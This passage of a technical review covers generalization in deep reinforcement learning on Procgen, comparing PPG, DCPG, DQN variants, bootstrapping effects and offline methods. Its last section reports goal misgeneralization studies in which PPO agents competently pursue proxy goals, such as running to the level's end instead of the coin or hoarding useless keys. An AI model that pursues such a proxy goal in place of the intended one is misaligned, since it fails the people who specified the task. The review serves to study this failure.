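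### Changing when the critic learns: PPG and DCPG

PPG puts information about values into the policy network, but only at certain times. It alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, separate policy and value networks learn much as in PPO, for 32 rounds of play. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict the value targets from all 32 rounds, using an extra output that has no other purpose. It minimizes

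$$L^{\text{joint}} = L^{\text{aux}} + \beta\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

Here $L^{\text{aux}}$ is the error of the value predictions, and the KL divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the phase began. The policy network can therefore learn features from the values without changing its behavior much.

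Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster. They attribute its success to reducing two problems with a shared network: the policy and value objectives interfere with each other, and they need different amounts of training on the same data. This explanation doesn't involve memorized levels. The policy did about as well with one pass over each batch as with more, while extra passes in the auxiliary phase helped, up to about six. PPG also did almost as well with a single network, as long as the value loss couldn't change the shared layers during the policy phase. So the timing of the value updates seems to matter more than having two networks.

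*DNA* (2022) also argues for separate networks, but because learning a policy is much noisier than learning values. Its agent gives each task its own network and settings, then transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network in a third phase. So if separating the two tasks improves scores, that alone doesn't show that value overfitting was the problem.

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, address memorization directly. Their agent, DCPG (delayed-critic policy gradient), has one shared network but trains the critic less often. While the policy learns, a penalty holds the value predictions near their old level:

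$$C_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t)\right)^2\right].$$

After 32 rounds of play, the critic learns from all the stored data while another penalty holds the policy in place. The critic therefore trains on larger, more varied batches, which should make recent screens harder to memorize. Its values also lag behind the improving policy, so they are too low early in training, but in most games they catch up by the end.

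Moon and colleagues also tried simpler ways of limiting PPG's value predictions. Lowering the value network's discount from 0.999 to 0.995 raised both training and test scores by about 10 percentage points on a scale where PPO scores 100%. Penalizing large value predictions helped by the same amount. But with either method, the predictions were still too low at the end of training.

To check whether the delay reduces memorization, Moon and colleagues measured the critic's stiffness, which compares the gradients of the value loss $J_V$ on two screens:

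$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{\nabla J_V(s) \cdot \nabla J_V(s')}{\lVert\nabla J_V(s)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla J_V(s')\rVert}.$$

A small update that reduces the error on one screen also reduces the error on the other if $\rho$ is positive, and increases it if $\rho$ is negative. A critic with low stiffness has to learn its screens more or less one by one. The researchers trained PPG and DCPG on up to 200 levels for 8 million steps and averaged $\rho$ over all pairs in batches of 16,384 screens. In most games, PPG's stiffness fell as the number of levels rose. In 12 of the 16 games, DCPG's stiffness was higher than PPG's at every number of levels.

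Moon and colleagues conclude that the delay makes the critic less prone to memorization. But the delay could also raise stiffness in another way. The gradient on a screen is the prediction error multiplied by the gradient of the prediction,

$$\nabla J_V(s) = \left(V(s) - \hat R\right)\nabla V(s),$$

where $\hat R$ is the training target. If the critic's values are too low almost everywhere, the errors mostly have the same sign, which tends to make the gradients point the same way. DCPG's values are too low early in training, and these runs were only about a third as long as the standard 25 million steps. Some of the extra stiffness may therefore come from the lag itself.

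To test how the delayed critic affects the policy's features, Moon and colleagues gave DCPG a second critic with its own network, trained it without the delay, and used it to calculate the advantages. The delayed critic could then influence the policy only through the features they shared. This agent scored 174% of PPO's test average, compared with 160% for PPG and 185% for the full DCPG, so more than half of DCPG's improvement over PPG seems to come from better features. This supports the idea that how a critic learns can help or harm a policy that shares its network, but it doesn't show that memorized levels are the cause.

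### Conflicting scores

The two papers rank the agents differently. These are their average test scores relative to PPO's, after training on 200 levels:

| Agent | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DAAC | 162% | 137% |
| IDAAC | 164% | 130% |
| PPG | 152% | 160% |
| DCPG | – | 185% |

Moon and colleagues used the published code for DAAC and IDAAC with one combination of settings for all games. They found that some settings had to differ between games to reproduce the original scores. This supports Jiang and colleagues' account of how IDAAC was tuned. IDAAC's lead over EDE and PPO may therefore owe more to tuning than the original paper's description suggests. The biggest drop was in Plunder, where DAAC's test score fell from 20.7 in the original paper to 5.6 in the new runs.

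PPG's generalization gap in Climber was also much smaller in the new runs. With a similar training score, it scored 8.1 on unseen levels, compared with 2.8 before. When two versions of the same algorithm differ this much, it is risky to attribute a single game's score to the algorithm's design.

### What the actor and critic encode

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the networks' features contain. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG under Procgen's easy protocol, each with shared and with separate networks. They then estimated the mutual information between the features and several other quantities, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about each quantity. The table shows how PPO's separate networks compared with its shared one:

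| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic encoded more about the level than a shared network did and the actor encoded less, as expected from the argument about value overfitting. The shared network kept 65% of the on-screen information about which level was being played, compared with 88% for the separate critic and 52% for the separate actor.

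An imaginary assembly line illustrates why the policy and the critic specialize. An agent inspects parts one by one and has to accept the good ones and reject the defective ones. It can act perfectly if it knows whether the current part is good, but to predict its return it also needs to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level. In this example, the ideal critic's features don't contain enough information to decide whether to accept a part. A DQN agent can't divide the work this way, because its estimates for accepting and rejecting have to reflect both the current part and what is left to inspect.

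PPO with separate networks did better than a shared network with four times as many weights, so extra weights don't explain the benefit of separate networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shared network as a risky compromise between the policy and value losses. If the value loss dominates, the features may predict returns well but serve the policy poorly, while the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training if the policy loss dominates.

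A separate network doesn't fully protect the policy from the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's features contained 37% more information about returns after the separation, even though the actor no longer learned to predict them. The actor extracted about the same share of this information from its screens as before, but the screens contained more of it. They conclude that the critic's advantage estimates steer the policy towards situations informative about returns. In their experiments, this influence on the data was generally associated with worse performance.

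One experiment added a training objective called MICo to push the actor towards encoding values. MICo arranges the features to reflect differences in value. In PPO, it raised the actor's share of the available level information from 52% to 85%, and it generally lowered scores, which fits the value-overfitting account well. However, the actor's share of the information about actions fell from almost 100% to 88%, which could also have lowered the scores.

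The results for PPG and DCPG fit that account less easily. With separate networks, PPG's actor kept 75.5% of the level information and DCPG's kept 76.4%, compared with 52.3% for PPO's. Yet both agents scored higher than PPO. Garcin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the generalization gap that rises with the level information in the actor's features, but an agent with a high limit can still have a small gap. They think PPG does well because its large, varied batches teach the actor things about value that hold across levels. When they varied the batch size, extra value training raised the level information, but performance improved only when the batches were large and diverse. An actor can apparently recognize its training levels and still transfer well if it has also learned features that work on other levels.

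Garcin and colleagues report two results that conflict with earlier work. First, PPO did better with separate networks than with a shared one, on both training and new levels, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had found sharing critical. One possible reason is that Garcin and colleagues trained the separate critic for nine passes over each batch and the actor for only one. Second, predicting advantages, the main new feature of DAAC, did not noticeably change performance. This weakens the evidence from DAAC that replacing values with advantages is what helps the policy transfer.

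### Does value overfitting explain DQN's scores?

All the agents in these experiments choose actions with a policy, so their critics' errors on new levels don't directly affect how they play. If critics memorize levels when they train on only 200, DQN probably does too, and because it has no separate policy, its errors would directly affect how it plays.

EDE's scores fit this explanation in Climber, Jumper, Ninja and Plunder, where its training lead over PPO didn't carry over to new levels. Raileanu and Fergus chose the first three games for their comparison of opening screens because memorized values were most apparent there. In these games, the agent sees only part of the level, and levels vary a lot in length. But EDE's lead carried over in several other games, and its average generalization gap was about the same as PPO's. This is at most weak evidence against value overfitting, since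 PPO's policy shares a network with its critic and may be affected by value overfitting too.

Value overfitting in its usual form can't explain why EDE did badly on its training levels in Miner and Maze, because memorizing levels should help there. Moon and colleagues suggest that it could also hurt training, because a critic that has memorized the screens it has seen may misjudge other screens in the same levels and so mislead the agent as it explores. This would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that DQN did about as well as PPO on single levels but worse on 200. It might also explain why giving DQN the level number didn't help, since a network that already recognized its levels would have learned nothing new from it. Both results have other possible explanations, however, and the stiffness measurements come only from PPG and DCPG.

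Value overfitting may lower DQN's scores, but it is unlikely to explain a difference in goals, because it relies on features that don't carry over to new levels. An agent that turns back because a new background has upset its value estimates is showing a capability failure. A value estimate can also favor a proxy goal, as a critic did in CoinRun, but an agent needs features that carry over to pursue that goal competently on new levels.

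Garcin and colleagues leave off-policy algorithms, which include DQN, to future work. One test of DQN would be to change the backgrounds, as Raileanu and Fergus did, and count how often the greedy action changes to one with a different effect. If the value estimates for all actions shifted by the same amount, the agent would behave as before and the errors would be harmless. Researchers could also train a separate policy network to copy a DQN agent's actions on the training levels. If the copy did better than the original on new levels, that would be good evidence that acting directly on learned values is part of the problem.

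## Is the learning rule at fault? Bootstrapping and fixed datasets

In several Procgen games, a new network that learns to copy a trained PPO agent does better on unseen levels than the agent itself. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) report this in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and attribute much of the original agents' weaker transfer to bootstrapping. A network that bootstraps trains towards its own predictions, which keep changing, and they argue that this pushes it to treat each screen separately. If they are right, better exploration can't fully fix DQN's generalization, because DQN bootstraps in nearly every update and has no separate policy trained without bootstrapping.

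### How training on one screen changes the others

Interference is the effect that training on one screen has on a network's predictions for other screens. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it with gradients. The gradient $\nabla V(x)$ lists how strongly the predicted value of screen $x$ responds to each weight in the network. The interference between screens $x$ and $y$ is

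$$\bar\rho(x,y) = \nabla V(x) \cdot \nabla V(y).$$

If this number is positive, a small update that raises the value of $x$ also raises the value of $y$. If it is zero, the value of $y$ does not change.

Suppose a network has one weight for each kind of object and predicts a screen's value by adding up the weights of the objects on it. Screen $x$ shows a coin and a saw, and screen $y$ shows only a coin. The gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so the interference is 1. If the prediction for $x$ is 2 too low and the learning rate is 0.1, both weights go up by 0.2. The value of $x$ rises by 0.4 and the value of $y$ by 0.2, even though the agent trained only on $x$. In a lookup table with a separate entry for each screen, the value of $y$ would not change.

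An agent therefore needs some interference to transfer anything. But *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with a lot of interference may still extrapolate incorrectly. For example, if the coin in screen $y$ were behind a wall, raising the value of $y$ would be a mistake.

Positive interference improves the prediction for $y$ only if both predictions are too low or both are too high. The stiffness that Moon and colleagues measured in PPG and DCPG accounts for this.

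### Less interference with bootstrapped targets

Bengio and colleagues first looked for a link between interference and transfer in a game made from labeled pictures. The agent starts with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the center of a picture. It can move the window to reveal more, or guess what the picture shows. The episode ends with a correct guess or after 20 steps. Each picture is the equivalent of a Procgen level, and the researchers tested the agents on unseen pictures.

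They trained Double DQN agents, REINFORCE agents and ordinary image classifiers, with training sets and networks of various sizes. They then calculated the correlation between a network's interference and its generalization gap:

| Learner | Networks with equally large training sets | All networks together |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Positive | Above 0.9 |
| REINFORCE | Mostly weak | Positive, but lower |
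| Double DQN | Strongly negative, given enough pictures | Weakly negative |

Among Double DQN agents with equally large training sets, those with less interference had larger gaps, as we would expect if they memorized their pictures one by one. But across all agents, the correlation was too weak to show a clear trend, and the number of training pictures accounted for most of the variation in the gap. Ordinary regression, where a network learns to predict fixed numbers, also gave a weak negative correlation overall. Part of the contrast with classifiers may therefore come from predicting numbers instead of categories, not from bootstrapping.

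An experiment on three Atari games gives better evidence, because it holds the data fixed. Bengio and colleagues recorded a trained Rainbow agent playing and trained new networks on the recordings. Some networks learned fixed targets, such as the returns Rainbow had earned or the values it had predicted, while others learned ordinary bootstrapped targets. With fixed targets, an update on one screen also reduced the error on screens up to about ten steps earlier or later. With bootstrapped targets, the benefit to neighboring screens was less than a tenth as large and faded faster. Differences in exploration can't explain this, since none of the networks explored.

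Bengio and colleagues suspect that inconsistent targets are the cause. Across six consecutive screens with no rewards and no discounting, the value of each screen should equal the value of the next. If a network predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each prediction is 1 lower than its target, and an update that raises several neighboring values at once improves all of them. If it predicts 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so the same update improves half of the predictions and worsens the other half. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN networks with both high interference and errors that often changed sign scored much worse than other networks.

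If this is the problem, relying less on bootstrapping should help. The researchers tested this on the Ms. Pac-Man recordings with TD($\lambda$), which gives more weight to real rewards and less to predictions as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Gradients on neighboring screens became more similar as $\lambda$ approached 1. Sarsa($\lambda$) did well in Jiang and colleagues' grid, but it can't have benefited in this way because it used a table and so had no interference. Learning from longer stretches of play may therefore help for more than one reason.

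### Learning differences before averages

Lyle and colleagues add an explanation based on the order in which an agent learns. They break the value function down into patterns, some of which change little from one step to the next while others flip back and forth. Each pattern has a number $\lambda_i$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in TD($\lambda$)), which is 1 for a pattern that stays constant and $-1$ for one that reverses at every step. For a table of values and a fixed policy, bootstrapping reduces the error in pattern $i$ according to

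$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\,\text{error}_i(0),$$

where $t$ is training time. With a discount of 0.99, the error in a pattern that flips shrinks at a rate of 1.99, and the error in a constant pattern at a rate of 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. An agent that learns from complete returns reduces both at a rate of 1.

For instance, imagine a game that alternates between two screens with true values of 10 and 8. All estimates start at 0. After one unit of training time, they are:

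| | Screen A | Screen B | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Learning from complete returns | 6.32 | 5.06 | 5.69 | 1.26 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.95 | −0.77 | 0.09 | 1.73 |

The bootstrapping agent has learned 86% of the difference between the screens but only 1% of their average value. A neural network that fits such targets early in training learns to give very different values to screens that may look almost the same. Lyle and colleagues argue that this effect persists. When they trained networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function, the networks made poor predictions for states between their training examples.

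To see how far trained agents treat screens separately, the researchers took a set of remembered steps and made one trial update on each, always starting from the same weights $\theta$. They recorded how each update changed the value of every screen in the set:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after the update on step $i$. In a lookup table, each update changes only its own entry, so the matrix $A$ has the highest possible rank. If the network had only one weight, every update would produce the same pattern of changes, and the rank would be 1. The researchers use an approximate rank, called the update rank, that ignores very small effects. A high update rank suggests memorization.

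In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose during training until its updates resembled those of a tabular learner. The rank stayed low when there were no rewards. On Procgen, Lyle and colleagues compared PPO with DAAC, which keeps its actor and critic in separate networks. Early in training, DAAC's critic, which learned only from bootstrapped targets, had the highest update rank in every game, and the actors had the lowest. Later, the actors' rank sometimes overtook the critic's.

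The Procgen results come from only ten training levels per game and don't include a DQN agent. They measure how updates spread between screens from those levels, not how well the agents play new ones. Comparing the critic with the actor doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the critic outputs values and the actor outputs probabilities.

The scores on new levels don't follow the pattern this theory suggests. If frequent rewards make value-based agents memorize, these agents should transfer worst in games that give rewards along the way, but EDE's gap was much larger in games that reward only completing the level. PPO's gaps differed in much the same way, so other features of the games may be hiding the effect of memorization. Still, this effect is not strong enough to determine which games a value-based agent can transfer in.

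### Copying a trained agent into a new network

If the early targets do the damage, distillation, which trains a new network to copy the finished agent, should avoid it. Lyle and colleagues first tried this with value-based agents on four Atari games. Some copies learned to predict all the original agent's action values, and others learned to predict which action it took. Both kinds were more likely than the original to choose the same action after the researchers added noise to the screen, and both behaved more consistently on blends of two screens. The copies that learned actions were the most robust, and in three of the four games they scored about as well as the original.

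These results suggest that an agent can find good actions by learning values and then pass them on to a network that is less sensitive to small changes. But testing on noisy Atari screens is a weak substitute for testing on new levels.

On Procgen, the researchers used their PPO agents as teachers and trained a new student network to match each teacher's action probabilities on screens from that teacher's play. Test scores rose significantly in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, and in the other games the generalization gap was generally no worse than the teacher's. Since the student trained only on stored play, it can't have done better by exploring more.

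But unlike its teacher, the student doesn't bootstrap, and its targets stay the same throughout training, whereas PPO learns from a policy that keeps changing. Lyle and colleagues credit both differences. Distilling a REINFORCE agent, which has no critic and never bootstraps, could help separate their effects. If its students improved as much as PPO's, the fixed targets would be the more likely cause.

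### Changing the Q-learning target

A more direct test is to keep Q-learning but change how it bootstraps. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, published in August 2026, a team at Peking University changes the target in three ways:

- The agent has 16 value networks, and the network that rates the next action is not the one that picks it. This extends double Q-learning.
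- If a step brought a positive reward, the target can't use the same action again at the next step.
- An upper limit, based on discounted returns along greedy play, keeps the targets from growing without bound.

The second change addresses what the team calls a self-reinforcing trap. Suppose an agent fires and earns a reward of 1. Training raises the value of firing on that screen and also on the next one, which looks similar. The target uses the maximum value on the next screen, so it tends to select firing again, which raises the first value further. With a discount of 0.99, repeated training on this one step could push the value of firing towards 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the reward never comes again.

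Here the problem is too much interference between neighboring screens, whereas Bengio and Lyle see too little. The two views are compatible because, as Lyle and colleagues note, weak interference may make bootstrapping more stable while leaving the network less able to generalize. An agent might learn to represent neighboring screens separately partly because this stops errors in its value estimates from feeding back into the targets it trains on.

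The evidence for the trap itself is limited. In the Atari game Alien, the highest-rated next action was the same as the previous one much more often than expected by chance. But in many games, repeating an action really is the best choice, and in those cases the new rule sets the target too low.

The agent also predicts quantiles of the return, averages all 16 networks when it chooses an action, and resets layers in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. It explores with ordinary $\epsilon$-greedy, and its share of random actions falls from 100% to 5% over the first 5 million steps. An exploration bonus like EDE's therefore can't explain any gain, although better value estimates may still lead the agent to more useful experience.

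The team tested its agent under Procgen's easy protocol. The next table shows the reported averages, then averages calculated from the paper's per-game scores using Procgen's standard constants.

| Measure | New agent, reported | PPO, reported | New agent, calculated | PPO, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

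The new agent's lead almost disappears on the calculated mean. Its scores in Heist and Maze were negative because it did worse than the masked policy. Counting both scores as zero would give the reported mean of 0.40, which may explain why the two means differ. The agent still leads on the interquartile mean, but that measure excludes both negative scores.

The new agent beat PPO in nine games and lost to it in seven. Most of its advantage comes from StarPilot (54.9 against 25.0), BigFish (18.1 against 3.0) and Dodgeball (16.0 against 2.2). It had smaller leads in CaveFlyer, Climber and Leaper. In Jumper, Ninja and Plunder, the two agents scored within 0.2 points of each other. PPO did clearly better in Maze (5.7 against 2.0), Chaser (5.5 against 1.9), CoinRun (8.8 against 6.0) and Miner (9.0 against 6.1). Without StarPilot, BigFish and Dodgeball, PPO's mean would be 0.37 and the new agent's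 0.26.

The paper describes its baseline as the official PPO implementation from the original Procgen work, but doesn't specify whether the team reran the code or reused existing scores. Its PPO scores differ from those in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (5.5 rather than 3.5 in Chaser, for instance), so they apparently come from different runs. The paper doesn't report the number of Procgen runs or the variation between them.

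EDE, which uses an exploration bonus, had the same mean test score as the new agent, 0.34, and also did especially well in StarPilot, BigFish and Dodgeball. Both agents predict quantiles and average several predictions of each value. These shared parts may account for much of EDE's success, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to exploration. The two agents come from different code and use different networks, and their scores sometimes differ (in Miner, EDE scored 0.7 and the new agent 6.1). Still, a value-based agent can evidently reach EDE's average without its exploration method.

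It is much less clear that the changes to the target were responsible. The team tested the parts of its agent separately only on four Atari games. Forbidding the repeated action clearly helped in Alien but made little difference in the other three, where the agent sometimes did slightly better without the rule. Resetting layers also clearly helped only in Alien. Increasing the number of networks from 2 to 16 helped more consistently. On Procgen, the team did not compare its agent with one that had 16 networks and an ordinary target, so the benefit there may come mostly from averaging.

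### Learning from the same recordings

Researchers can rule out differences in exploration by training every agent on the same recorded play. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the agent takes no actions until testing. Mediratta, You and colleagues used this setting on all 16 Procgen games in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They recorded PPO agents on 200 levels per game, used 50 other levels to choose settings, and tested the offline agents on 100 more.

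Offline Q-learning can't correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, as ordinary DQN eventually does, so it may keep training towards an inflated value for an action that never appears in the recordings. Mediratta and colleagues tested three methods that address this problem. Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to those in the recordings. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the recordings. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) doesn't use the values of unrecorded actions during training, and it learns a separate policy that imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those with high estimated values.

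The comparison also included three methods that don't bootstrap. Behavioral cloning learns to predict the recorded action from the screen. Behavioral Cloning Transformer does the same with a transformer, a network that can take in a sequence of earlier screens and actions. Decision Transformer also receives the return it should aim for.

The first set of recordings had a million steps per game from fully trained PPO agents. Behavioral cloning scored highest of the offline methods on both training and new levels, with a large lead on new ones, but it still scored below the original PPO agents. This comparison favors imitation because the recordings already show expert play, so cloning can copy the actions without estimating which ones are good.

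The second set removed some of this advantage. It mixed expert play with play from an earlier version of each PPO agent that scored half as much. Behavioral cloning again did best on training and new levels. But the average generalization gap was similar for all the methods, which Mediratta and colleagues take as a sign that the methods generalize similarly well. Cloning scored higher on new levels because it had learned the training levels better. In this comparison, offline Q-learning had more trouble learning from many levels than transferring what it had learned.

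The transformers' results are also evidence against a simple explanation based on bootstrapping. When trained on expert recordings, they scored close to behavioral cloning on the training levels but far below it on new ones, where they did no better than the Q-learning methods. The Behavioral Cloning Transformer and ordinary behavioral cloning both learn by copying actions, so the learning rule can't explain the difference between them. The type of network, or its access to earlier screens, apparently matters a lot.

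Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested the agents on a single level, which gives the strongest evidence for offline Q-learning. With expert recordings, most methods did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed recordings, the Q-learning methods matched or beat behavioral cloning, so they can learn good play from imperfect examples, but this experiment didn't test transfer to new levels. The single-level results resemble Jiang and colleagues' finding that DQN matched PPO on single levels and fell behind on 200. Since the offline agents didn't collect their own data, exploration can't be the only reason value-based methods struggle with many levels.

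All the offline methods did better on new levels when the recordings covered more training levels, but adding more play from the same levels did not improve transfer much.

These experiments can't show how PPO and DQN would compare on equal data. PPO needs new data from its own play, so none of the offline methods is a version of PPO. Behavioral cloning copies actions without using rewards. Offline learning may also exaggerate the harm from bootstrapping. In Bengio and colleagues' Atari experiments, learning from one screen helped Q-learning agents more on neighboring screens when they played for themselves than when they learned from recordings.

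### A small test in four rooms

*Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarazona Rodriguez, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares IQL with behavioral cloning in a much simpler game. The agent has to find a goal in a grid of four rooms whose walls and doorways can change position. Tarazona Rodriguez trained both methods on 40 layouts, with recordings that ranged from perfect play to completely random moves.

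One test used situations the agent could have reached within a training layout, like the new corner in Jiang and colleagues' grid, and the other used layouts it could never have reached. Behavioral cloning did better than IQL in both tests with every kind of recording, and its average reward was 160% to 280% higher in the first test. IQL did best with varied recordings, such as expert play with a quarter of the moves replaced.

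IQL also scored poorly on its training layouts. On reachable new situations, behavioral cloning kept about 40% of its training reward, while IQL kept about 80% with mixed recordings. As with the offline methods on Procgen, a low test score here doesn't imply a large loss in transfer.

Tarazona Rodriguez warns that the results depended strongly on the random seed. He adapted IQL himself from a version for continuous actions, so its failure on the training layouts may reflect his implementation or settings. IQL did best after about 500 training steps and behavioral cloning after about 5,000, but the main comparison tested both after 50,000. The thesis therefore adds only a little support to the Procgen results.

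### How much the learning rule explains

When the data is fixed, bootstrapping still reduces how much an update on one screen helps with others, and offline Q-learning still has trouble learning many Procgen levels. Bootstrapping therefore probably causes part of DQN's difficulty with varied levels, however well the agent explores. The evidence that bootstrapping makes an agent lose more of its skill on new levels is weaker, because offline Q-learning had about the same generalization gap as behavioral cloning on mixed recordings.

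No experiment here reliably shows how much of the difference between DQN and PPO comes from the learning rule. PPO's critic also bootstraps, so the amount of bootstrapping and how the agent uses its value estimates may matter more than whether it bootstraps. One way to measure the effect would be to train QR-DQN agents on identical Procgen recordings and vary only the number of real rewards each target includes before it bootstraps. If including more real rewards raised training and test scores equally, bootstrapping would mainly be hindering learning, whereas a larger rise in test scores would mean that it was also hindering transfer.

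## Goal misgeneralization in PPO agents: the moved coin and the passable wall

An agent can keep nearly all its skill on new levels and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed to close the gap between training and test scores. When the researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

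### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

To separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations for an agent's path $\tau$, which is the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes. Either the agent is trying to maximize some reward function $R$, or it is a "device" $d$, a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it without aiming at anything. Averaging over all the candidates of each kind gives the probability of the path under each explanation:

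$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are the candidates' prior probabilities. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths there. The calculation can also suggest which goal the agent is pursuing, because the probability of each candidate $R$ given the path is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

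Suppose an agent in a grid of 400 squares takes the shortest route to a square 20 moves away, and only one of the four moves is best at each step. An agent that heads for that square but moves at random with probability $\epsilon$ would take this route with probability $(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\epsilon)^{20}$. Averaged over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, this is about 0.063. If all 400 squares are equally likely goals, this one contributes about 0.00016 to $p_{\text{agt}}$. Completely random moves would produce the same route far less often, about once in a trillion tries.

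The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote a program to generate the paths, and no agent did any learning. The devices could react only to the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable path.

| Behavior | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being goal-directed |
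|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the paths that lead to the goal's old position, the two logarithms differ by 15.9, a factor of about 8 million in favor of a goal-directed agent. The definition therefore classifies all four behaviors correctly, and low reward distinguishes the misgeneralizing policy from the one that finds the goal wherever it is.

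This tests the definition under easy conditions, since the list of possible goals is short and includes the right one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In the Procgen experiments, they instead judge the agents' goals from where the agents go.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little extra training would make it perform the task well. Without this condition, an agent that runs right because it can't reach a coin on a high platform might count as having the wrong goal.

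### CoinRun with the coin moved

In the training levels, the coin was in its usual place next to the end wall, and reaching it ended the episode. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps and found the same behavior across several random seeds.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, much as the masked policy does on ordinary levels. The researchers estimated this base rate by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

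Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than the base rate, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them, although "move right" describes most of what they did.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a fraction of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher fractions reduced it further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. The other 98,000 vary in layout, enemies and artwork, but this variety doesn't help an agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

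### Mazes, keys and chests

In the ordinary Maze game, the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later put it in random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar color. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to get there. An agent with no preference would have gone to each about half the time. The objects were placed randomly in both training and testing, so position can't explain the result.

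The training reward fits "reach yellow things" just as well as "reach lines", so the agent's choice is a failure only if the designers wanted it to reach lines. The experiment is better evidence that something other than the reward determines the choice, such as which feature is easier for the network to learn.

Keys and Chests, which the researchers adapted from Heist, differs from these games because the proxy goal never matched the rewarded one exactly. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. It is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

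On the test levels, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. These detours delayed the remaining rewards and lowered the discounted return. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

PPO's updates could produce this habit. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and the critic predicts a return of 3 before the agent picks up a key and 4 afterwards, because there is always another chest to open. Picking up the key then has an advantage of about 1, ignoring discounting, although it brings no reward itself. On the training levels, the critic's prediction is correct and keys are worth collecting, but both stop being true once there are more keys than chests. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that keys may be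 easier to learn as a goal because the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer, since otherwise it would fail on new levels. There must also be a proxy goal for it to learn. These conditions don't determine which goal the agent will learn.

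### What the critic values

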